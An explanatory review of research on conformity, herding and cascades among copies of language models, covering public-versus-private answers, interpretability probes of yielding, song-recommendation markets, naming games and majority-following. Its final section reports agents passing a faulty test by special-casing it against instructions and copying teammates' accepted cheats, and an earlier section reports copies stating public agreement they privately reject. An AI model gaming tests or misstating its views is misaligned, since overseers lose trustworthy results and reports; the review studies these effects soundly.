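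The fruit question keeps the test simple but also limits it. The prompt assigned the private preference without giving reasons for it, and neither fruit is the right answer. Someone who slightly prefers apples might well vote for bananas in front of colleagues as a courtesy, and the group would lose nothing. Some of the added sentences also carried information. For instance, the one about future collaboration included the fact that the model had worked with these people before, which might make their taste a better guide. Five of the six models also ran at a temperature of 0 or 0.1, so 120 runs of one prompt come close to repeating a single answer.

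Bito and colleagues also gave the models an invented record of past meetings in which others kept backing one speaker. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more than an unfamiliar one, which may be reasonable if popular speakers tend to have good ideas. Three models followed a stranger more often if the stranger wore the popular speaker's shirt colour, even though shirt colour is irrelevant to fruit. One model did the opposite, and two never followed the stranger.

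### Answers off the record

Copies that talk to one another can give public answers that differ greatly from their private ones. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model spend five rounds discussing a decision, such as whether to promote someone or submit a manuscript. Whenever a copy spoke, they also asked it for an off-the-record answer in the same context and promised that the other copy would not see it. In some runs, the prompt included a fact that gave one copy a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as an obligation to the other copy or an upcoming evaluation.

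That copy's public and private choices differed 39.9% of the time with such a fact, compared with 2.8% without one. In one discussion, the copy said privately that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for the promotion too weak. Across the ten models, the rate ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

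A gap like this can have causes other than normative influence. Two samples from the same model can differ by chance, and asking off the record may itself encourage dissent, since people rarely go off the record to repeat what they just said in public. Neither explains much of the gap here, because the same procedure produced a gap of only 0.5% when the added facts supported the copy's own position.

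Role-play is harder to rule out. The prompt describes a person whose career depends on a colleague, and a novelist continuing that story might also have the character flatter the colleague in public and complain in private. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues therefore treat the private answer as a second output to compare with the first, not as evidence of what the model believes. The cause matters little to someone who reads only the public discussion, because either way the copy's agreement reflects its social position and not the merits of the case.

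*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) relied even more on assigned roles. It put 20 copies of a model in a discussion of a policy, such as a return to the office, and gave 16 of them private objections to it. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of these objectors made only neutral or supportive statements in public. The prompt included an instruction to fit in and a statement that others seemed to favour the policy, but without either, the range was still 52% to 92%. However, YS asked for private views only before the discussion, so some copies may have changed their minds during it.

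YS interprets the result as pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately reject a norm but each thinks the others accept it. Copies of three models did underestimate the opposition afterwards, putting it at 42% to 66% when it was 80%. If this mistake kept them quiet, correcting it should have led them to speak. YS tested this by having one agent announce that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed. Open opposition then rose by more than 30 percentage points in 36% of discussions with Llama 3.3, 25% with GPT-4o, 8% with GPT-4o-mini and none with Kimi-K2.7. A vaguer remark that several people shared the speaker's concerns worked better with the first three, so a mistaken belief about the others cannot be the whole explanation.

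Copies also hide their disagreement more often when their evidence is weak. Mansuri and colleagues found that copies hid it least often on HiddenBench, where one private fact can rule out an option, and most often on medical cases, where even the crucial clue was weak. A copy that goes along in public may therefore have had only weak grounds for disagreeing.

### Reading a fact that nobody stated

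A private answer is still a reply to a prompt, so the prompt's wording can affect it. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the models' internal activity instead. They first gave copies multiple-choice questions and tried to infer from this activity which letter each copy would have chosen by itself. The method failed a basic check in which a coordinator ordered copies to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer. The method did not rank the copy's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases.

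Ni and Zou then looked for an intermediate fact leading to the answer. To name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model can first work out that the country is Spain and then that its capital is Madrid. The intermediate fact, Spain, appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Each copy first answered alone, and Ni and Zou kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, which was the right answer to a different question. Just before the copy answered again, with its first answer still in view, Ni and Zou checked whether its internal activity still represented the original middle fact.

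They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A model processes text in a series of layers. At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers, and the software turns the last layer's list into probabilities for the next token. The lists in the middle layers are not readable in this way. The lens estimates how a small change to a middle layer's list *h* would alter the last layer's list, averaged over many ordinary texts:

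*J* = E[∂*h*ₗₐₛₜ / ∂*h*].

Multiplying *h* by *J* approximates the last-layer list, which the software can turn into a ranking of words. The top words are those the model is inclined to output, now or later in the text.

In one example, a Claude model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" part of the list with the equivalent for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

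Ni and Zou measured how often the original middle fact was among the lens's top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They then subtracted the rate for a control, such as a country from an unrelated question. A score of 1 would mean the middle fact always made the top 100 and the control never did. They chose which layers to read using separate questions and registered the choice before the main test. The scores in the table are for copies that yielded to the three peers.

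| Model | Yielded | Score for original middle fact | Yielded with first answer hidden | Score with first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With their first answers in view, yielding copies of the first three models clearly still represented the original middle fact, while those of Llama barely did. But the peers had affected the copies' representations as well as their words. On the same questions, the score for the original middle fact was lower after a copy yielded than when its peers had agreed with it, by about a tenth for Qwen3.5-4B and by half or more for the others. On average, yielding copies of the first three models represented both answers to some extent, with scores of 0.40, 0.21 and 0.16 for the middle fact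 behind the peers' answer. The Sagrada Familia question is only an illustration, because three of the four models never yielded on questions about capitals. Most of the evidence comes from other questions, such as which country a person was born in, where the middle fact is the city.

A copy that can see its earlier answer, "Madrid", might work back from it to the middle fact, Spain. To check this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)". In all four models, copies that yielded still represented the middle fact, so they could work it out again from the question.

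Hiding the answer also raised Qwen3.5-4B's rate of yielding from 8% to 89%. Deutsch and Gerard's students likewise yielded far less after writing down their own answers, but a copy can show the same effect without feeling committed to its answer. Once its own answer is hidden, the text contains only the wrong answer, repeated three times. Hu and Qu found that repetition can overturn right answers even when it isn't attributed to a speaker. Hiding the answer lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 71%, so a visible first answer doesn't protect every model.

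The peers' argument also mattered. In one version, they gave the same wrong answer but named the right middle fact, so their mistake was in the last step. Qwen3.6-27B then yielded 6% of the time instead of 39%, and Llama 8% instead of 90%, though Gemma hardly changed. If the copies were only matching their peers' answer, they should have yielded about as often in both versions.

### Whether the copy still disagrees

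Ni and Zou use the term "silent dissenter" for a copy that yields but still represents its original middle fact. They stress that representing a fact is not the same as believing it. For example, someone who now accepts that a building is in Italy may still think of Spain on hearing its name.

One control helps with this problem. A coordinator told copies to state the wrong answer regardless of what they believed, and nearly all complied. The score for the middle fact was then 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.04 or less for the other three models. In those three models, the question alone does not produce a high score, so the higher scores after peer pressure suggest that copies were still working toward their original answer. But a low score, like Llama's 0.03, is no evidence that the peers persuaded the copy, because copies that were only following orders also scored near zero in most models.

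A model can also represent something without using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. The model then named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Ni and Zou therefore tested whether strengthening the original middle fact would restore the original answer in copies that had yielded. In Qwen3.5-4B it did so in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control fact. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, which is weaker evidence. It had almost no effect in Gemma or Llama, although strengthening the original answer directly worked in all four models. The Qwen results are ambiguous too, because adding "Spain" to a copy that the peers had fully persuaded might also make it say "Madrid".

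According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested, the lens is a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and produce false positives, and its errors probably matter more when researchers change a model's activity than when they only read it. When the cutoff is the top 10 words instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models, though the original middle fact still ranked above the control on average in all four. Ni and Zou could use only questions for which a model already knew every step, which were between 3% and 9% of their main collection. They had also planned a test with people as the middle facts, but dropped it after it failed their checks on trial data.

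Scripted peers that repeat one sentence are also unlike real copies, which give reasons and can change their answers. When Ni and Zou had three live copies debate, only Llama yielded to wrong peers often enough to measure (29 cases). Its score was 0.20, compared with 0.03 with scripted peers.

If live copies often represented the right answer internally while stating a wrong one, a vote based on their internal activity should be more accurate than a vote on their stated answers. Ni and Zou tested this by counting, for each copy, the candidate answer that the lens ranked highest. After one round of debate, this vote was less accurate than the ordinary one for all four models, for example 71% against 76% for Qwen3.5-4B. It was more accurate only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, after many copies had switched to answers that none of their peers had given, which Ni and Zou could not explain.

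## Populations that see a running count of choices

Scripted peers give the same answer no matter how many copies yield to them, but in a large population the copies can create the majority they respond to. If each copy sees how often earlier copies chose an option and then adds its own choice to the tally, a small chance lead may keep growing. Cascade theory predicts this when reasoners choose between two answers one after another. An experimenter who wants to test whether it happens in practice has to run the process several times from the same starting point, as a study of music listeners did twenty years ago.

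### The Music Lab study

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site assigned each visitor to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In a repeat with new visitors, the eight worlds with counts ranked them by downloads.

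The independent world showed how much each song appealed to people who chose for themselves. The counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict. Ranking the songs by downloads strengthened both effects. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Someone who saw only one world could not have noticed this. As Salganik and colleagues point out, people who see more of one another's choices seem to agree more about music, so the winners look predictable in retrospect. The same can happen in politics. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) showed Americans which party was more likely to agree with each of 20 statements. For 13 of the statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another.

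### Thirteen populations of copies

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models, using only one model in each population. For every model, an independent world of 1,440 agents saw no counts. Eight worlds of 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order, and another eight of the same size saw the titles ranked by count. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total.

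A music generator wrote 48 new songs, so the models could not have learned about their popularity in training. The agents took turns. Each one looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics without audio, and decided which of the four to recommend, if any. In the worlds with counts, each agent saw the counts both when it picked titles and when it read lyrics, and its recommendations raised them before the next agent's turn. The agents exchanged no messages.

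If all the agents had received the same prompt, their choices in the independent world would have been little more than repeated samples from the same probabilities. Hashemi and colleagues therefore gave each agent a persona with an age, a gender, a country, and a favourite and second-favourite genre of music. A teenager who likes metal may pick different titles from an adult who likes jazz because the agents' contexts differ, even though their weights are the same.

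A persona gives the agent a taste but no information about the songs. The agent learns about the songs from their lyrics, and it reads the lyrics of only four of the 48. The counts can therefore be useful evidence about the other 44, so an agent that gives them some weight is not necessarily deferring.

### Distance from independent judgment, and unpredictability

Both of the main measures use a song's market share, its proportion of all the recommendations in a world. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the shares in a world with counts are from those in the independent world:

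*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)),

where *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share in the world with counts, *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world, and the sum covers all the songs. *D* is zero if the two sets of shares are the same. Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every song's count before calculating it, to avoid dividing by zero.

Unpredictability measures how much the worlds with counts differ from one another. For each song, one takes the difference between its shares in two worlds and averages this over all pairs of worlds. The average over all *K* songs is then

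*U* = (1 / *K*) Σ average of |*p*ⱼ(*i*) − *p*ₖ(*i*)| over all pairs of worlds *j* and *k*.

Suppose there are only two songs, A and B, and agents who see no counts give A 60% of their recommendations. When agents see counts, A gets 90% in one world and 20% in another. Each song's share differs by 0.7 between the worlds, so *U* is 0.7. *D* is 0.23 in the world where A won and 0.33 in the world where B won. If A had received 90% in both worlds, *D* would be 0.23 in each but *U* would be zero, because the agents would have moved away from their independent choices in the same way both times.

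With 48 songs, *U* is always small because the average song's share is only about 2%. Multiplying *U* by half the number of songs gives a more intuitive figure, the proportion of recommendations that would have to move to different songs for two worlds to match. In the two-song example, this is 70%.

### What the counts changed

The counts moved every model away from its independent choices. The models' average *D* was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab with counts alone, and about four times with ranking added. The ratio fell because ranking increased people's divergence by a larger factor than the models'. Models that did not reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranking. GPT-5 came close to the human figure with ranking, and the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

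The worlds also diverged. Without counts, two random halves of a model's independent world differed in only about 7% of their recommendations. With counts and ranking, the average difference between two worlds was about 37% for reasoning models and 70% for the others. The human figure was about 30%, based on the value of *U* that *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives for the original data.

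Random sampling alone could not have produced such differences, because the two halves of the independent worlds, which had no counts, differed less. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce the differences. In the models that did not reason, both *D* and *U* were slightly higher on average at the lower temperature.

To see how much the first few choices mattered, Hashemi and colleagues compared the market shares among the first 30 agents in each world with those among all later agents. They also compared the final shares with those in the independent world. The table gives the correlation for each comparison, where 1 would be a perfect match.

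| Population | Independent world (counts) | First 30 (counts) | Independent world (counts and ranking) | First 30 (counts and ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.740 | 0.316 | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.672 | 0.888 | 0.633 | 0.844 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.375 | 0.758 | 0.317 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.792 | 0.118 | 0.998 |
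| Average of 5 reasoning models | 0.738 | 0.878 | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of 8 other models | 0.487 | 0.866 | 0.336 | 0.932 |

The first 30 agents would resemble later ones to some extent even without influence, since they have the same weights and similar personas. But 30 agents are a small sample, and the independent world has 1,440, so if the agents had judged for themselves, the independent world should have predicted later choices better. Instead, the first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor for all 13 models with ranking, and for every model except GPT-5 with counts alone. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds with ranking, later agents reproduced the early shares almost perfectly, whatever the songs were like.

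More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between rank on a general index of capability and rank in divergence was −0.85 with ranking and −0.55 with counts alone. Most of the reasoning models were also the more capable ones, so it is hard to tell whether capability or reasoning matters more. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, stayed much closer to its independent choices than DeepSeek-V3.1, which was run without reasoning, although the two have similar scores on the index. But Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed closer without reasoning than GPT-5 nano did with it. The most capable model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the current best, so newer models may herd less on a task this simple. Hashemi and colleagues expect this, but warn that harder tasks, direct communication and incentives to agree could increase herding again.

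### Whether an early lead wears off

A chance lead does little harm if later choices correct it. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued that people's later choices usually do. He split the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds that showed download counts, the later half matched the independent ranking more closely than the earlier half did.

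Even deliberately false counts did not fully prevent this. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment on the same kind of website, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. But when van de Rijt compared pairs of songs whose counts had been swapped, the worse song's advantage always shrank over time.

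Hashemi and colleagues ran the same test on copies and found them less reliable. Some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others moved away from it. With ranking by count, the average change was close to zero. Reasoning models diverged less, but that did not ensure they corrected themselves.

According to Van de Rijt, a worse option A keeps its lead only if the next person chooses A with a probability at least as high as A's share of the earlier choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If the next group give equal weight to their own preferences and the earlier choices, they choose A 55% of the time. Once the second group is as large as the first, A's overall share has fallen to 75%, and the people after them choose A only 45% of the time.

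More generally, suppose each agent gives a weight *w* to the earlier share *s* and 1 − *w* to the independent preference *q*, and so chooses A with probability

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*q*.

This is lower than *s* whenever *s* is above *q* and *w* is below 1, so the lead always shrinks in the end. But the gap between *s* and *q* falls only in proportion to *n*^−(1 − *w*), where *n* is the number of agents so far. With a weight of 0.5, the gap halves each time the number of agents quadruples. With a weight of 0.9, the number must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. Between the 30th agent and the 720th, an early gap would shrink by 80% with a weight of 0.5, but by only 27% with a weight of 0.9. A world of 720 agents may therefore be too short to reveal a slow correction, and Hashemi and colleagues do not claim that correction would never come.

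A lead can last indefinitely if agents exaggerate the majority, for instance by choosing A 90% of the time when 80% of the others have. Some models do this. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to majorities of different sizes on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. For more than 60 of the pairs, Gemma 3 27B followed the majority strongly enough that a group could stay with the opinion it would otherwise have rejected. An operator can measure this response in a single copy before starting a large population. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used such measurements to predict how widely a post would spread in networks of 1,000 agents.

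People in Music Lab may have corrected early errors because they kept judging the songs for themselves. Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. Each download therefore added the listener's own judgement to the count. Van de Rijt suggests that this made the counts more useful over time. Early listeners did not know which of the 48 songs to try and missed many of the best ones, whereas later listeners could start with songs that others had heard and liked.

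The language models saw the counts again while reading the lyrics, so the numbers could affect their judgement of a song as well as their decision to read it. Hashemi and colleagues' main measures combine the two effects. When the researchers let agents pick 12 titles instead of four, the average *D* in worlds with ranking fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the reading limit seems to explain part of the herding, though much of the herding remained without it.

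### How far the comparison with people holds

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a "qualitative benchmark", because the two experiments differed in many ways besides who took part. People heard songs and downloaded them for themselves, while agents read the lyrics to different songs and recommended them to others. Visitors to Music Lab could try as many songs as they liked, and at least half tried no more than one, whereas the agents always read four. The agents could make up to 2,880 recommendations in one world, compared with roughly 800 to 1,000 downloads in a human one, so their counts may have grown faster.

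The order of the songs also complicates the comparison. People strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models showed almost no such preference. When the list is ranked by count, some of what looks like herding in people may come from this preference, in which case the true difference between people and models is larger than measured. Hashemi and colleagues propose a test that would put the most popular songs at the bottom. The results with counts alone do not have this problem, because each agent saw the titles in a new random order.

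Models may also recognise the experiment they are in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) examined an earlier study that told a single agent how many others had chosen each answer, and found that advanced models quickly guessed the study's purpose. When the agent instead had to infer the others' opinions from a group conversation, herding fell sharply and sometimes disappeared. This result may not apply to populations that use counts in their ordinary work, such as agents choosing which reported bugs to fix first.

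### What parallel worlds can reveal

Sound pooling and herding look much the same within one world, because both lead hundreds of agents to favour a few songs. Researchers can distinguish them by running several worlds. The early counts differ between worlds by chance, because the first choices in each world are a small random sample of the same tastes. If agents gave these counts only as much weight as a small sample deserves, and otherwise relied on the lyrics, every world would collect more and more evidence about the same songs. The worlds' rankings should then become more alike and approach the independent ranking. Herding instead magnifies the early differences and makes the rankings diverge.

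Distance from the independent world is weaker evidence of deference than distance between worlds. If agents used the counts well, they might all read the best few songs, which would raise *D* without any deference. In the two-song example, both worlds would then give A 90%. A fact about the songs should have the same effect in every world, so it cannot explain why different songs win in different worlds.

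A large *U* does not prove that any particular agent deferred, because cascade theory shows that a group can lose evidence even if everyone in it reasons perfectly. Nor does a small *U* prove that the agents were right, because a shared error would appear in every world. If shared weights make a title attractive for no good reason, for example, the copies will favour it in all of them. The copies already had strong favourites without seeing any counts. Their recommendations in the independent worlds averaged 0.45 on a scale of inequality from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for the people's downloads.

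The count is also a poor summary of the evidence. A song that 50 of its 200 readers recommended has a higher count than one that 9 of its 10 readers recommended. *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* uses a mathematical model of Music Lab to show that social influence always increases the expected number of downloads if the site ranks songs by estimated performance. Agents might likewise do better if they saw how many others had read a song as well as how many had recommended it.

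### Whether it matters that taste has no right answer

Nobody can be wrong about which song is best in the way that a copy can be wrong about whether 8,051 is prime, so herding may seem harmless here. The agents also had a good reason to consider popularity, because they were choosing songs to recommend to others. *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* found evidence in two laboratory studies, with music and short films, that other people's opinions can help someone predict their own enjoyment, though its theoretical model implies that the benefit depends on how similar the people's preferences are.

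The experiment, however, compares each population with the same model's choices when its agents cannot see one another's choices, so it needs no outside standard of good music. If a company asked 720 copies which songs its customers might like, it would presumably want to learn about the songs. But from the most extreme populations, it would mainly learn which songs the first few agents happened to recommend.

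Running counts can also do harm when questions have a right answer. In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt had people answer two-option questions one after another. Participants who saw how often earlier participants had chosen each option were individually right more often than those who didn't, but their majorities were wrong more often, as cascade theory predicts.

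According to the European University Institute's 2020 report *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative*, people's early errors on easy questions eventually disappeared, but a wrong early majority on a hard question persisted even after 100 people had answered. Earlier experiments had found that seeing others' votes improves a group's decision if everyone first votes independently and can then revise their vote.

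## Agreement on conventions and on conduct

Two copies writing parts of one program may disagree about whether to call a variable "user_id" or "customer_id". Neither name is true or false, but the program works only if both copies use the same one. A copy that adopts its partner's choice makes no mistake, even if it has no evidence that the choice is better.

Agreement on a convention doesn't need facts to support it, but it can still be illegitimate if the choice matters to people outside the group or if someone entitled to decide has already ruled it out. For example, if the company's style guide requires "customer_id", ten copies that agree on "user_id" all violate it.

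### How pairs of copies settle on a word

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how copies form conventions in the naming game. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population each pick one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the population. The prompt gives agents the goal of getting as many points as possible, not of reaching general agreement.

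With these payoffs, it is rational to follow the majority. If a partner will pick word A with probability *p*, the expected payoffs are

A: 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

B: 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 100 − 150*p*.

A is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. If *p* is 60%, for example, A earns 40 points on average and B earns 10. Here the partner's choice determines which answer is right, whereas normally it is only evidence.

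Every population consisted of copies of one model. Running thousands of real copies would have cost too much, so Flint and colleagues recorded the probability that the model would pick each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used these probabilities to simulate the agents. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "straight" and "gay".

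Most populations settled on a single word, but often not the one a fresh copy would have favoured. Sometimes interaction amplified a slight preference until the population almost always chose that word. In other cases, copies that started out neutral reliably settled on one word, or copies that preferred one word settled on the other. For the pair "her" and "his", fresh copies of all four models had nearly the same preferences, yet populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his".

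A preference can seem to arise without a cause because a copy that is neutral with an empty memory may not stay neutral. Suppose a model at first picks words A and B equally often, but picks A 55% of the time after a mismatch. Testing fresh copies would not reveal this bias, but every mismatch would push the population slightly toward A.

Whether this small push decides the outcome depends on the size of the group. In a small group, the first meetings depend largely on luck, and whichever word gets ahead soon fills every agent's memory. In a large group, the luck averages out, leaving the push. GPT-4o copies were neutral between "White" and "African" at the start, but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 almost always. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on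 the model and the words. Single Llama copies preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of six or more reversed this preference.

Comparing parallel populations exposed the herding among the music recommenders, but it would be misleading here because large populations of one model pick the same word in every run, even though neither word is better.

Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. The choice can still matter to people outside the group. If copies that write a company's letters settle on "his" for every customer whose sex they don't know, they will agree with each other but use the wrong word for about half of those customers. Flint and colleagues also asked the models to predict what a player would choose, to avoid triggering safety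 refusals, so the results may not apply exactly to copies that choose for themselves.

### Following a majority of a thousand

The agents in the naming game had a reason to match, but copies also follow a majority when nothing rewards them for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this with ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in Science Advances in August 2026). All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and half began with the letter "k" and half with "z". At each step, a randomly chosen agent saw a list of the other agents' current letters and replied with the "opinion" it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and nobody had told them to agree.

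Let *m* be the difference between the numbers of agents supporting the two letters, divided by the size of the group. It is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first letter. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent picks the first letter closely follows

P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss. If β is 1, a 60% majority attracts about 60% of new choices, so it doesn't grow. If β is 2, the same majority attracts 69% and grows until about 98% of the group agree. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others.

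Complete agreement requires a stronger majority force in a larger group. Even when all the others support one letter, an agent picks the other with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% if β is 2. That leaves about one dissenter in a group of 50, so the group will soon agree completely by chance. In a group of 1,000 it leaves about 18, who will almost never all switch at the same time. A group of *N* agents can therefore reach full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly

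½ ln *N*.

This threshold rises from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β falls as the group grows, so a group can agree only up to the size at which β meets the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. The limit rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions.

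These models are old, and the limit may have little to do with social life. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found no limit for two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. The limit also disappeared for GPT-4o when the prompt gave the number of agents supporting each letter. Itkin concludes that large groups fail to agree because the models misread a narrow majority in a long list. But GPT-4o correctly identified the more common letter at any group size when asked only that, and De Marzo and colleagues found little difference between models in simple counting. Perhaps GPT-4o can count a long list but does not do so carefully when asked only which letter to support.

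The agreement of 1,000 copies on "k" is no evidence that "k" was the better choice, because neither letter was better. The experimenters randomly swapped the labels during each run to cancel any preference for one of them, and another run could just as easily have ended with "z". In Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo describes the result as "conformity in its purest form" and warns against reading it as proof that agents can already collaborate on complex tasks. Still, the tendency to follow a majority would be useful to copies that had to pick a file format or a meeting time without a leader.

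### When the options are not equally good

The same tendency is harder to defend when the options differ in merit. In their later study of 100 pairs of opposing opinions, De Marzo and colleagues had to add a term *h* for the model's own preference:

P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

A positive *h* has the same effect as a larger majority for the first opinion. If β is large enough and *h* small enough, a group that starts on the side its members like less can stay there. When β is 2, for example, this can happen whenever *h* is below about 0.27. If *h* is just below that value, copies in an evenly split group would choose their preferred opinion 74% of the time, yet a group that started on the other side could stay there with about 85% of its members supporting the opinion they like less.

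Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved toward self-identification. When 90% of the copies started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the model's preference for renewable energy was so strong that the groups chose it from every starting point. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on either side of the gender question.

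Outsiders can exploit this. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes research on humans suggesting that a committed minority can overturn a convention once the minority reaches a critical size. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 that had settled on self-identification. The group switched and did not switch back when the 35 left. For some pairs of opinions, fewer than 5 such agents would have been enough.

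The prompts gave no arguments, and the models answered with little or no reasoning, so the experiment probably overstates how easily copies would give up a considered view. But it does show a majority influencing copies on a question where it shouldn't. Majority support doesn't make a policy better, as it does a convention like driving on the left, and the list of names and opinions gave the next copy nothing with which to judge the policy.

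### A cheat in the shared record

Copies can also converge on conduct that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade the agent to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs. If the task was impossible, the agent was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

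In most experiments, the agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. The first 14 experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the teammates were copies of one model. Only the last three tested other models.

Working alone, 7% of the Luna copies cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 94% of the copies that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Influence may not explain the whole gap. The records in these teams came from live agents, and copies of one model may tend to cheat on the same problems, so copies that saw a cheat could have been working on problems where many would have cheated anyway.

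Vaid's other experiments avoid this difficulty by deliberately placing a cheat in the record. The table shows how often agents cheated depending on how many accepted cheats they could see.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect remains large for all three. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may reflect its training, but Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

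None of the experiments compared copies with teammates running on another model, so it isn't clear whether identical weights make cheating spread more easily. They might, since Luna copies imitated cheats written by real agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Code from a copy may look more like what the model would write itself, though the two kinds of cheat could also have differed in quality.

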